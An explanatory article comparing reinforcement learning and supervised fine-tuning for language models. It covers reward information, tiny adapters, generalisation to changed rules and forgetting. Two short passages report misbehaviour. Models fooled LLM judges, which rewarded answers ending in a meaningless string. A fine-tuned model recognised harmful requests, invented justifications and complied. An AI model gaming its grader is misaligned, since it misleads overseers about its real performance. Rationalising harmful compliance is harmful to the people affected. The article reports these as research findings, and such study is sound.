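The first row describes a model guessing at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A pass would give it as much information as seeing the answer, but it would pass only once in 100,000 attempts on average, and each failure rules out just one option. In the second row, seeing the answer is still about 80 times as informative. These comparisons measure, in bits, the earlier problem of rarely sampled successes. The same problem lowers the earlier total for 320,000 results, to at most about 150,000 bits if the model solved every problem 10% of the time.

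On a fair comparison, a pass-or-fail result can never be more informative than the right answer, because anyone who knows the answer can work out whether an attempt would pass. The formulas seem to contradict this when p is above 50%. At p = 0.9, they give 0.47 bits for the result and only 0.15 for seeing the answer. But the first figure is an average over both possible results, while the second is the surprise of one particular answer.

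### Information per unit of computation

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that RL provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pre-training for the same amount of computation.

In pre-training, picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model soon learns which tokens are common and then learns to use the context. Ord therefore assumed that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pre-training. For RL, he assumed one pass-or-fail result per response and at least 10,000 tokens per response for reasoning models of the time, which gives no more than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents on long software tasks, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, which gives no more than 0.000001 bits per token. Pre-training therefore supplies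 about 30,000 times as much information per token as RL in the first case and 3 million times as much in the second, so the low end of his range must refer to shorter responses.

As a check, Ord divided the size of GPT-4's weights by the number of tokens in its training data, using rough estimates for both, and again got about 3 bits per token. But this counts every bit used to store the weights. If a network can hold only about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, GPT-4 could have stored about 0.2 bits per training token. That is still about 2,000 times the limit for a 10,000-token response with one score.

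Ord's figures are limits on what a model could learn, and a higher limit does not guarantee more learning. Credit for partial success can raise the limit for RL, although he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. The bits also differ in value, since success at a task matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He guesses that low information limits breadth. RL can make a model very good at the tasks developers choose, but he expects it to produce fewer unplanned abilities than pre-training did.

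In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described reinforcement learning from a single final score to Dwarkesh Patel as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may write for a minute and receive one number, which training then applies to every token. If the model tries several wrong approaches before finding the right answer, training makes those approaches more likely too. A person would look back over the solution and decide which parts went well.

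This complaint is about how training uses the score, not how much information the score contains. Undeserved credit cancels out on average, as the earlier example of "multiply" and "add" showed, but this takes extra samples. Scoring each step would reduce the number of extra samples needed, but Karpathy warns that models learn to fool the language models that act as judges. In one case he described, the judge gave full marks to solutions that ended in the meaningless string "dhdhdhdh". He still considers RL better than imitation alone, because a model can find solutions that no person demonstrated.

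### Thirteen parameters

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, an adapter that can be smaller than a rank-1 adapter, with as few as one parameter. TinyLoRA finds the main directions in each frozen weight matrix and combines them using fixed random matrices. Training sets only a few numbers that control the combination, and many layers can share them.

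The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

| Trained parameters | RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The RL run went through 7,500 problems three times with four responses to each, so it produced 90,000 pass-or-fail results. The adapter could store at most about one bit for every 430 results. The limit of one bit per response is therefore far above what the adapter could store, and the number of bits a model receives is a poor guide to how many it needs.

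The size of the gain depends on how one tests the starting model. Elsewhere, Morris and colleagues report GSM8K accuracy of 88.2% for the starting model and 91.8% after training 13 parameters, a gain of about 4 points instead of 15. They also tested harder problems. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full training, so the tiny adapter achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training.

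Such a small adapter also leaves little room for memorising the training problems. A standard bound makes this precise. Suppose training selects one of 2ᵏ possible adapters using n problems. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new problems of the same kind falls short of accuracy on the training problems by at most

√( (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The bound is about 10 percentage points when k = 208, n = 7,500 and δ = 0.05. With 3 million 16-bit parameters, it is far above 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive more refined guarantees of this kind.

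### Little to learn or little to change?

The adapter experiments show that a small change to these models is enough to improve their mathematics. This is consistent with the bit count, but it does not confirm that small adapters suffice because the scores supply little information. The models may instead have already had nearly everything they needed.

Morris and colleagues suggest the second explanation, that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the model and training only has to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. Differences between models support this. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and with fewer than five parameters Llama barely improved. Both received one score per response, so the limit on information per response cannot explain the difference, but Qwen's exposure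 to similar problems in pre-training might explain it. Larger models also needed fewer trained parameters to get close to the results of full training, as one would expect if they already knew more.

Small adapters may also do well partly because their low rank keeps training stable, a reason unrelated to how much information a score carries. *Structure Over Scale* reports that, with GRPO and moderate batch sizes, raising an adapter's rank past a threshold made performance collapse.

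Researchers would need a task on which the starting model succeeds often enough to learn but has to change a great deal to do well in order to separate these explanations. All the experiments by Thinking Machines Lab and by Morris and colleagues rewarded correct answers in mathematics, so they don't test that case.

### Bits about the task and bits about the wording

Another reply to the pessimistic figures is that most of the information in a demonstration is irrelevant to the task. If a solution could continue with either "so" or "therefore", the writer's choice may carry a whole bit, but it doesn't affect whether the answer is right. SFT still trains the model to predict that word, while in RL the credit and blame for such choices cancel out. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT needs larger adapters because they have to store this irrelevant detail as well as useful structure.

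In RL, a random reward set by a coin toss for each response supplies a full bit, the maximum for a pass-or-fail reward, but no information about the task. In the earlier experiments, such rewards sometimes changed a model's accuracy by 20 points or more in either direction. The number of bits in a reward therefore does not measure how useful the reward is, or even how much it will change the model.

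The reply holds only when the starting model is already close to what the developer wants, so that a few relevant bits of information can be enough to reach a good policy. Learning a language from scratch takes far more information than pass-or-fail scores could practically supply, and much of what the model has to learn in that case is the details of wording.

### Does imitating one's own successes work less well?

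One could test the reply by training a model to copy its own correct responses. SFT computes a loss on every token, as it does with any demonstration, so it may seem to receive thousands of bits where RL receives one. If RL still does better, one could conclude that the extra bits are mostly noise.

The reasoning is flawed because the model wrote the responses itself, so their tokens contain no outside information about the task. The only new information is which responses passed, and RL receives that too. As in the three-answer example, copying a correct response the model has just sampled gives the same update as rewarding it with 1. The test therefore compares two ways of using nearly the same information.

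The evidence that RL does better is also mixed. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, repeatedly sampled four responses to each of 1,024 problems and trained the model on the correct ones. This raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.6% to 52.3%. When they added PPO's probability ratio and clipping, it reached 56.1%, against 56.3% for GRPO. On a small Llama model, the same two methods scored 27.6% and 28.4%. Training on successes alone improved the model faster than GRPO at first. After about 100 rounds it slowed, because the model's responses had become less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

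*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) found a much larger difference on artificial counting problems. Qwen3-4B-Base got 67.3% of the test problems right before training, 69.6% after SFT on its own correct responses to 100 problems of mixed difficulty, and 78.8% after GRPO on the same problems. The model wrote all the responses for SFT before training began, whereas GRPO sampled new ones at every step. On a narrower selection of problems, sampling new responses before each of three rounds of SFT recovered about 30% of GRPO's advantage over SFT.

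Easy problems also dominated the SFT data, because the model solved them more often. Hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses, and most of GRPO's gain in that comparison came on hard problems. Chaudhry acknowledges that a better balance or more frequent sampling might narrow the gap. This form of SFT did worse on one kind of problem with one small model, which doesn't establish that training a model on its own correct responses necessarily does worse than GRPO.

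The clearest remaining difference is what happens to the failures. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found that SFT could match GRPO on mathematics once it used them, with Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their method treats the old model as a mixture of two policies, one that writes only its correct responses and one that writes only its wrong ones. If the success rate is p, then

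π_old = p π⁺ + (1 − p) π⁻

The goal is to learn π⁺. Since π_old and p are known, any choice of π⁺ determines π⁻, so π⁺ can be learned from failures by making them more likely under π⁻. Suppose p is 0.25 and the old model gives a certain wrong answer 30% of the time. If π⁺ also gives that answer 30% of the time, so does π⁻. Lowering its probability to zero under π⁺ raises it to 40% under π⁻, so fitting π⁻ to the failures makes them less likely under π⁺.

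At the start of an update, this loss gives each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of −p / (1 − p), which is −1/3 when the success rate p is 0.25. The earlier GRPO advantages for this success rate, 1.73 and −0.58, have the same ratio. Chen and colleagues scale the weights for each problem to match the GRPO advantages exactly, and prove that the two methods then have the same gradient as long as every update uses fresh samples from the current model.

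## A card game and a navigation task: which method generalises to changed rules

Most of the comparisons so far tested a model on the kind of problem it had trained on. SFT and RL may also differ in how well they generalise to new kinds of problem. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. Their title has become a common summary of the difference between the two methods. Later papers dispute that summary, mostly by changing the demonstrations.

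In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of these face cards. The prompt stated the rule each time. With a king, a queen, a three and an ace, 10 + 10 + 3 + 1 is a correct answer under the training rule. Under the test rule, the same cards add up to 29, and a correct answer is 12 × 3 − 13 + 1.

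In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through the streets of New York. At each point it chooses to turn, move forward or stop. During training it named its turns by compass direction, such as "northeast". In the test it had to write "left" or "slightly right" instead.

Chu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images. They first trained it with SFT on each task, then trained one copy further with SFT on expert answers and another with PPO, using equal computation. The table shows how each copy did under the changed rule on the text-only versions of the tasks.

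| Test under the changed rule | After the first SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, hands solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

RL improved both scores and SFT lowered both, but most of the gap comes from the drop under SFT. In the card game, the RL model still failed 85% of the hands. The navigation scores measure accuracy on single steps, so they are higher than the model's chance of completing a route. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets 91.8% of steps right finishes a ten-step route about 42% of the time, while one that gets 80.8% right finishes about 12% of the time.

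The results had the same pattern when the model had to read the cards or street views from images, and when the rule stayed the same and only the images changed. After training on black suits, the model's score on red suits rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and fell to 13.7% with further SFT.

### Answer format and repeated attempts

RL needed a round of SFT first to fix the model's output format. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses from which the scoring program could not extract an answer, so it had no useful rewards to learn from. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained successfully without the SFT step, which the researchers put down to its different base model. Too much SFT was also a problem. RL could not restore the lost performance when it started from a checkpoint that already got less than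 1% of navigation steps right under the changed rule.

Besides a score, the RL model also received messages from a verifier. After a wrong answer, the verifier added a message to the prompt, for example that the formula was incorrect, and the model tried again. It had up to five attempts in the card game and two in navigation. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. When the researchers varied the number of card-game attempts but kept computation constant, the gain under the changed rule was 0.48 percentage points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. Most of the benefit therefore depended on repeated attempts, which the main SFT examples did not contain.

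Chu and colleagues tested whether SFT did worse because its training prompts lacked failed attempts and verifier messages. They added both, but the model still got worse under the changed rule. They concluded that memorisation comes from SFT itself rather than its data. But every example still counted face cards as 10, so the new data varied the mistakes but not the rule.

### A rule that never changed

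If a rule is the same in every training prompt, reading it does not help the model predict the demonstration. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that SFT had taught the model to ignore the rule. They repeated the card game with two other models and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For the Sokoban test, they renamed the moves, so that "1" might mean "up".

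One test separated playing badly from ignoring the rule. The prompt stated the new rule, but answers were scored by the old one. In Sokoban, and in the card game with Llama 3.1 8B, the models scored about as well as on the original task, so they could still play but were following the rule they had trained on. Qwen2.5-7B was an exception in the card game and kept some ability to follow the new values.

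Lin and colleagues then varied the rule during SFT. For example, face cards might all count as 8, all count as 9, or count as 7, 8 and 9 for jack, queen and king. The prompt always included the rule. This greatly improved performance on card values the models had not trained on. When the prompt contained a new rule but answers were scored by the old one, the models' scores collapsed, as one would expect if they had started to read the rule in the prompt.

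This explains how SFT failed but not why RL did better, since the rule was just as constant during RL. RL probably disrupted the model's existing habit of following instructions less than SFT did. The prompts may also have been confusing. One example prompt from Chu and colleagues for the changed card game gives the new values at the top but counts face cards as 10 in its output instructions. That may be an error only in the figure, but if the real prompts contained it, low scores would be harder to interpret for both methods.

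SFT on bare answers did poorly on harder versions of the game, with five cards or with numbers from 14 to 19, even with varied rules. Demonstrations with written reasoning helped, and SFT with both varied rules and written reasoning matched or beat the RL models in these experiments. However, Lin and colleagues took the written reasoning from correct responses by a Qwen3-8B model that they had first trained with RL on the same tasks.

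### Matching the number of responses

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, moved the dispute to a more realistic setting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on twelve sets of questions about other things, including science, planning, booking flights and everyday physical common sense. RL sampled eight responses to each problem. Earlier comparisons had typically given SFT one demonstration per problem, so the researchers increased the SFT data in stages:

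1. **Same problems.** One correct response to each problem, or about 15,000 in total.
2. **Same solvable problems.** One correct response to each of the roughly 10,000 problems that the model solved at least once during RL.
3. **Same number of correct responses.** About 39,600.
4. **Same total.** The correct responses plus about 98,600 wrong ones, or about 138,000.

The demonstrations came from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model that had just finished RL.

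| Training | Responses | Average on the twelve other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.8 |
| RL | about 138,000 | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses | about 15,000 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's responses | about 15,000 | 38.7 |
| SFT on 70% RL model, 30% Qwen3-14B | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's responses | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's responses | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
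| SFT on 90% RL model, 10% Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

Stage 2 used fewer examples than stage 1 but gave better results outside mathematics. RL makes this selection automatically, since the model learns nothing from groups of attempts that all fail. SFT performed nearly as well as RL after stage 3 and matched it after stage 4.

Surprisingly, copying wrong answers did no harm. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade samples of the wrong responses, and the models rated the reasoning mostly or entirely correct in 82% and 91% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong responses with extra correct ones changed the average only from 43.7 to 43.4. Extra computation did not explain the improvement, since three passes over the 39,600 correct responses took nearly as much computation as one pass over all 138,000 but gave a lower average outside mathematics.

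The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, about one standard error of the difference. That standard error reflects only the choice of test questions, because the researchers did not repeat the training runs. With a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, an equal mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. These results support a tie better than a win for SFT.

### Demonstrations from a model trained by RL

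The experiment shows that SFT can pass on most of what RL achieved, including the improvement outside mathematics, much as smaller models learned from copying R1. That counts against the claim that the SFT objective itself leads to memorisation. The experiment does not show that SFT can replace RL, because nine tenths of the responses in the best mixture came from a model that had already learned by RL. To build this dataset, a developer must first run RL and then sample the finished model.

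The source of the text mattered more than the training objective. SFT on about 138,000 of the RL model's responses gave an average 0.1 points lower than RL. Using Qwen3-14B's responses instead lowered the average by another 7 points. The RL model and the learner started as the same network, so the RL model's wording and methods were probably closer than Qwen3-14B's to what the learner would have written anyway.

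Four of the twelve tests account for nearly nine tenths of RL's average gain over the base model. One of them, MMLU-Pro, has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options on many academic subjects. The base model scored 9.2% on it, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B response per problem 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so a score of 1.1% suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the expected form. Part of the apparent generalisation may therefore reflect answer format rather than reasoning, as in the card game.

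Another explanation from Hou and colleagues is that larger datasets include more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They used a language model to label the methods in each response, and it identified 138. Of these, 101 appeared at least 100 times when the dataset had one response per problem from the RL model, and 132 did when it had eight. When they left responses that used the rarer methods out of training, the number of correct MMLU-Pro responses in which the trained model used such methods fell from 108 to 40. This shows that the demonstrations affect which methods a model uses, but it is weaker evidence that rare methods caused the higher averages.

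They also prove a result for a very small transformer on questions with K correct answers, each reached by a different method, where the new test may require any one of the methods. SFT does well if each required method makes up at least 1/log K of the demonstrations, but is right at most half the time if each makes up no more than 1/K. RL learns all the methods equally, but the proof assumes a network that initially gives every correct answer about the same probability. In the earlier three-answer example, RL increased the lead of the answer that was already more likely, so a real model trained with RL may also fail to learn rare methods.

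### Training length, data quality and model strength

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), SFT generalised even though all the demonstrations came from another model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model became much better at mathematics but improved little or got worse on several other tests. Many studies stop at about this point, but they continued training for eight passes.

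| Test | Before SFT | After 20 updates | After 640 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 41.8% | 28.3% | 63.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 36.1% | 68.9% |

On the programming test, average response length rose from 765 tokens to about 22,000 after 40 updates, then fell to 12,500. The model seems to have copied the length of the demonstrations before it learned to use the extra reasoning well. When training ran for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate, scores eventually fell on most tests, including mathematics.

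Ren and colleagues also found that, with the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples worked better than one pass over 20,000. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 59.9% and 46.8%. Hou and colleagues found instead that distinct responses helped more than repetition. The demonstrations in Hou and colleagues' study came mainly from a model similar to the learner, which may have made them easier to learn in one pass, but neither paper tests this explanation.

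The quality of the solutions also mattered. When the researchers used human-written solutions of uneven quality to the same problems, the LiveCodeBench score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%. They also trained the model on Countdown, a game very similar to the one used by Chu and colleagues, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on demonstrations of this game alone, which included long reasoning with trial and error, raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.7% to 41.7%. It also improved programming, but instruction following got slightly worse. Imitating solutions to a number game can therefore teach methods that are useful elsewhere, at least when the solutions show how the player searched.

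A weak model may not benefit from training on the same mathematics solutions as the 14B model. After that training, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 58.9% to 56.2% on MATH-500 and from 14.3% to 9.4% on GPQA Diamond. Its responses stayed very long, and in one it repeated the same check dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

Training on demonstrations with long reasoning also made the 14B model more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a test of such requests, the share it answered with seriously harmful content rose from 20.0% to 53.7%. When the researchers kept only the final solutions in the demonstrations, the share rose to 23.3%. The model trained on long reasoning often noted that a request was dangerous, then wrote a justification, such as educational use, and complied.

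Ren and colleagues compared this SFT with GRPO on the same problems, for the same number of updates. SFT scored 66.0% on AIME 2024 and 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, while the better GRPO run scored 19.7% and 44.0%. Chu and colleagues found the opposite, but SFT here had the advantage of demonstrations from a stronger model. The two methods also used different amounts of computation, and Ren and colleagues do not treat the result as a general ranking.

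### What changes inside the model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the difference in the networks' internal activity. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with SFT and with RL. To compare the copies, they used a sparse crosscoder, an extra network that describes the activity of several models using one shared list of features. Each feature is a pattern of activity, and only a few are active at a time. For each feature k, the crosscoder learns a vector for the base model and another for the trained model, and the sizes of these vectors show which model uses the feature more:

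share of feature k = size in the trained model / (size in the base model + size in the trained model)

A share of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a share near 1 means almost only the trained model uses it. Most features were near 0.5 after either kind of training, but SFT produced many more features with a share above 0.8 than RL did. The features most specific to the SFT model appeared early and changed little afterwards, while those most specific to the RL model kept changing until late in training.

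The researchers next looked for features behind the improvement outside mathematics. They collected questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong, and kept the features that were more active in the RL model on all five tests. This left 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Switching them off made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of those questions, depending on the model and the test. Turning them up in the base models, with no further training, corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

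The RL model had answered every selected question correctly and the base model none, so changes to their answers could only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. On multiple-choice questions, even random changes would correct some answers. These figures are therefore best compared with the effect of altering randomly chosen features. Shi and colleagues did find effects in the same directions on two tests they had not used to choose the features.

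They interpret the results as evidence that the base model already had the relevant knowledge and that RL made it easier to use. The test scores are consistent with this. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, RL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 20.1%, about what guessing would give, to 50.5%. The larger model scored 77.6% before training, 76.1% after RL and only 30.1% after SFT, so RL preserved an ability that model already had.

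The internal differences in this study may not be due to the training objective alone, because the SFT models copied a teacher's reasoning while the RL models learned from their own responses. SFT on the RL model's responses might have produced far fewer new features.

### What a fair comparison must hold equal

The winner changes with the source of the demonstrations and with what the researchers matched.

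| Study | Source of the SFT responses | What the researchers matched | Better on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Expert answers without reasoning | Starting checkpoint and computation | RL |
| Hou and colleagues | Mostly the RL-trained model | Problems and total responses | About equal |
| Ren and colleagues | A stronger model, with long reasoning | Problems and number of updates | SFT, on reasoning tests |
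| Shi and colleagues | A teacher model's reasoning | Base model and training dataset | RL |

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same checkpoint, including any SFT needed to fix the format, and train on the same problems with the same variety of rules. The number of distinct responses, including failures, is also the same for both. The computation used to generate those responses is counted too, which for SFT includes producing the demonstrations. If the RL model gets a verifier's messages and several attempts, the SFT examples should include them too, and both models should have the same number of attempts in the test.

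Each method also needs enough training and its own tuning. Researchers should use questions outside the final test to decide when to stop training, and repeat the runs with different random seeds. The scoring should distinguish a wrong answer from a correct one in an unexpected format.

The source of the training responses is the hardest thing to match between SFT and RL. If SFT copies the learner's own successful responses as it produces them, the two methods become nearly identical, as the three-answer example showed. If SFT copies another model's responses, the methods differ in their training text as well as their objective. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, the match was inexact because SFT copied the finished RL model, while RL had learned from the responses of earlier, weaker versions. Training SFT on the responses generated during the RL run would better isolate the effect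 of the objective. A developer deciding whether to use RL at all needs a different comparison, in which SFT may use only demonstrations that would be available without that RL run.

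## Learning a new task without losing old ones: the effect of training on the model's own outputs

A model that improves at one task in post-training often gets worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the previous section's example, SFT on mathematics made one model much worse at everyday questions, while RL hardly changed its score on them.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied this difference in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one new task at a time, either mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For RL, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o the chemistry ones, and the researchers kept only responses with correct answers. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered common sense, general knowledge, instruction following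 and programming.

Because a model that learns less usually forgets less too, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the methods at equal accuracy on the new task. As the new skill improved, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly constant with RL but fell with SFT. In mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a large loss on the old benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can also forgot less with RL than with SFT when tested on opening and closing drawers. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so larger size did not protect against forgetting.

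### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best one was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, averaged over prompts from the new task:

E[ KL(π₀ ‖ π) ]

It is large when the trained model gives little probability to responses that the starting model often wrote. A developer can compute it during training without testing old abilities.

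RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers built a toy task. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 it may answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers used its accuracy on those to measure forgetting. In one version of SFT, the label was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. In another, even digits were randomly labelled 0 or 4, and odd digits 1 or 5. RL rewarded any digit of the correct parity.

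When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the results from both methods fell on a single curve. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each candidate explained (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, trained model first | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
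| Size of the changes in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the changes in internal activity (two measures) | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The first two values are so close that the toy task gives little evidence for either order. In the language models, R² was 0.71, a weaker fit that the researchers attribute to noise in their estimates. They acknowledge that they have no mechanism to explain why a larger change on the new task would damage old abilities.

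Others had suggested that RL preserves abilities because it changes only a small share of the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues attributed the small share to the 16-bit number format used in training, which rounds very small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer confined to a few weights.

### Correct answers at different distances

The example with three answers shows how two equally accurate models can be at different distances from the starting model. The starting model gave probabilities of 0.2 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.3 to C, and only C was wrong. The table shows the results of training with each method, in very small steps with exact gradients, until the model is right 99% of the time.

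| Policy | A | B | C | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest possible | 28.3% | 70.7% | 1% | 0.78 |
| RL | 9.0% | 90.0% | 1% | 0.89 |
| SFT on demonstration A | 97.9% | 1.1% | 1% | 2.61 |

SFT moves the model much further because it also replaces B, which was already a correct answer. Copying B instead would give a divergence of about 1.3, so the distance depends on which correct answer the demonstrator chose. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) proves a related result for a simple classifier. Fitting the demonstrator's preferences among correct answers can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disrupt earlier predictions, even when every demonstration is correct.

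Removing the wrong answers from the starting model's distribution and scaling up the rest gives the correct policy closest to that model. In the toy task, the researchers could calculate this target for every picture. SFT on labels drawn from it caused even less forgetting than RL, so SFT does not cause more forgetting than RL when its target is close enough to the starting model.

Small training steps may be part of the reason RL did not do equally well in the toy task. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradients converge to the closest correct policy, but the proof requires the model to fit its current successes almost completely before it samples again. Ordinary training takes only a small step each time. In the example, those steps increase B's lead over A, so RL ends up at 0.89 instead of 0.78. If A and B started out equally likely, exact gradients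 would keep them equal and RL would reach the closest policy.

In another toy experiment, the researchers used SFT to copy the outputs of a network already trained by RL. The copy matched the original on both the new task and the old one, within noise. RL had found a set of correct answers near the starting point, and SFT only had to reproduce it. The final distribution therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm that produced it, at least in this small network. Neither experiment used a language model, where nobody can list all the correct responses to calculate the ideal target.

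### Four training objectives

In RL, the model writes the responses it is trained on, and training can push it away from bad ones. Either difference from SFT could reduce forgetting. To separate their effects, Shenfeld and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the chemistry questions with four objectives.

| | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sampled from the current model** | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
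| **Written in advance by other models** | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Here it took the correct response y_w from the SFT data and a wrong response y_l from an outside model, and minimised

−log σ( log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) − 1 )

This raises the probability of the correct response relative to the wrong one.

GRPO reached high accuracy with little forgetting and a small KL divergence. REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, although wrong responses earned a reward of 0 and so contributed nothing to its training. At the same accuracy, SFT caused far more forgetting and moved the model further from its starting point. SimPO's results resembled SFT's, so learning from wrong responses did not prevent forgetting. The difference came from whether the model trained on its own responses. The experiment covered one task and one model, and SimPO differs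 from GRPO in more than the source of its responses, but the comparison of REINFORCE with GRPO is fairly clean.

### SFT on a model's own successes

REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline is a form of SFT. Let p be the model's success rate on a prompt, and let q be the distribution of its correct responses:

q(y | x) = π(y | x) r(x, y) / p

The policy gradient then becomes

∇J = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) = p × Σ q(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x)

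The last sum is the SFT gradient with the model's own correct responses as the demonstrations. In the three-answer example, two sevenths of the successes are A and five sevenths are B. SFT on that mixture gives an update of (0.086, 0.214, −0.3). Multiplying this by the success rate of 0.7 gives (0.06, 0.15, −0.21), which is the average RL update found earlier.

The factor p gives less weight to prompts that the model rarely solves. A developer who collects one correct response per prompt and runs SFT on those responses removes that factor, so hard prompts count as much as easy ones. This is called rejection sampling, because the developer samples responses and rejects the wrong ones. In expert iteration, the developer repeats the process with the newly trained model.

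The equality holds only while the responses come from the current model, and this condition matters a great deal. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on instruction following, general knowledge and the number game Countdown. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost, on average, on tasks they were not being trained on.

| Model and new task | SFT on a 70B model's responses | SFT on own successes, sampled once | GRPO |
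|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction following | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, general knowledge | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Sampling successful responses once, before training, helped on instruction following but left heavy forgetting on the other tasks. With new responses sampled at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. The researchers also ran SFT on the responses saved from a GRPO run, the comparison proposed at the end of the previous section. That model learned slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more, so SFT on the saved responses reproduced most of RL's advantage.

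Thinking Machines Lab found an extreme case of the same problem. It ran SFT on Qwen3-32B using the model's own unfiltered responses, which on average should leave the model unchanged, but instruction following got worse at every practical learning rate. The suggested explanation is that any finite batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model and the remaining responses no longer match its new distribution.

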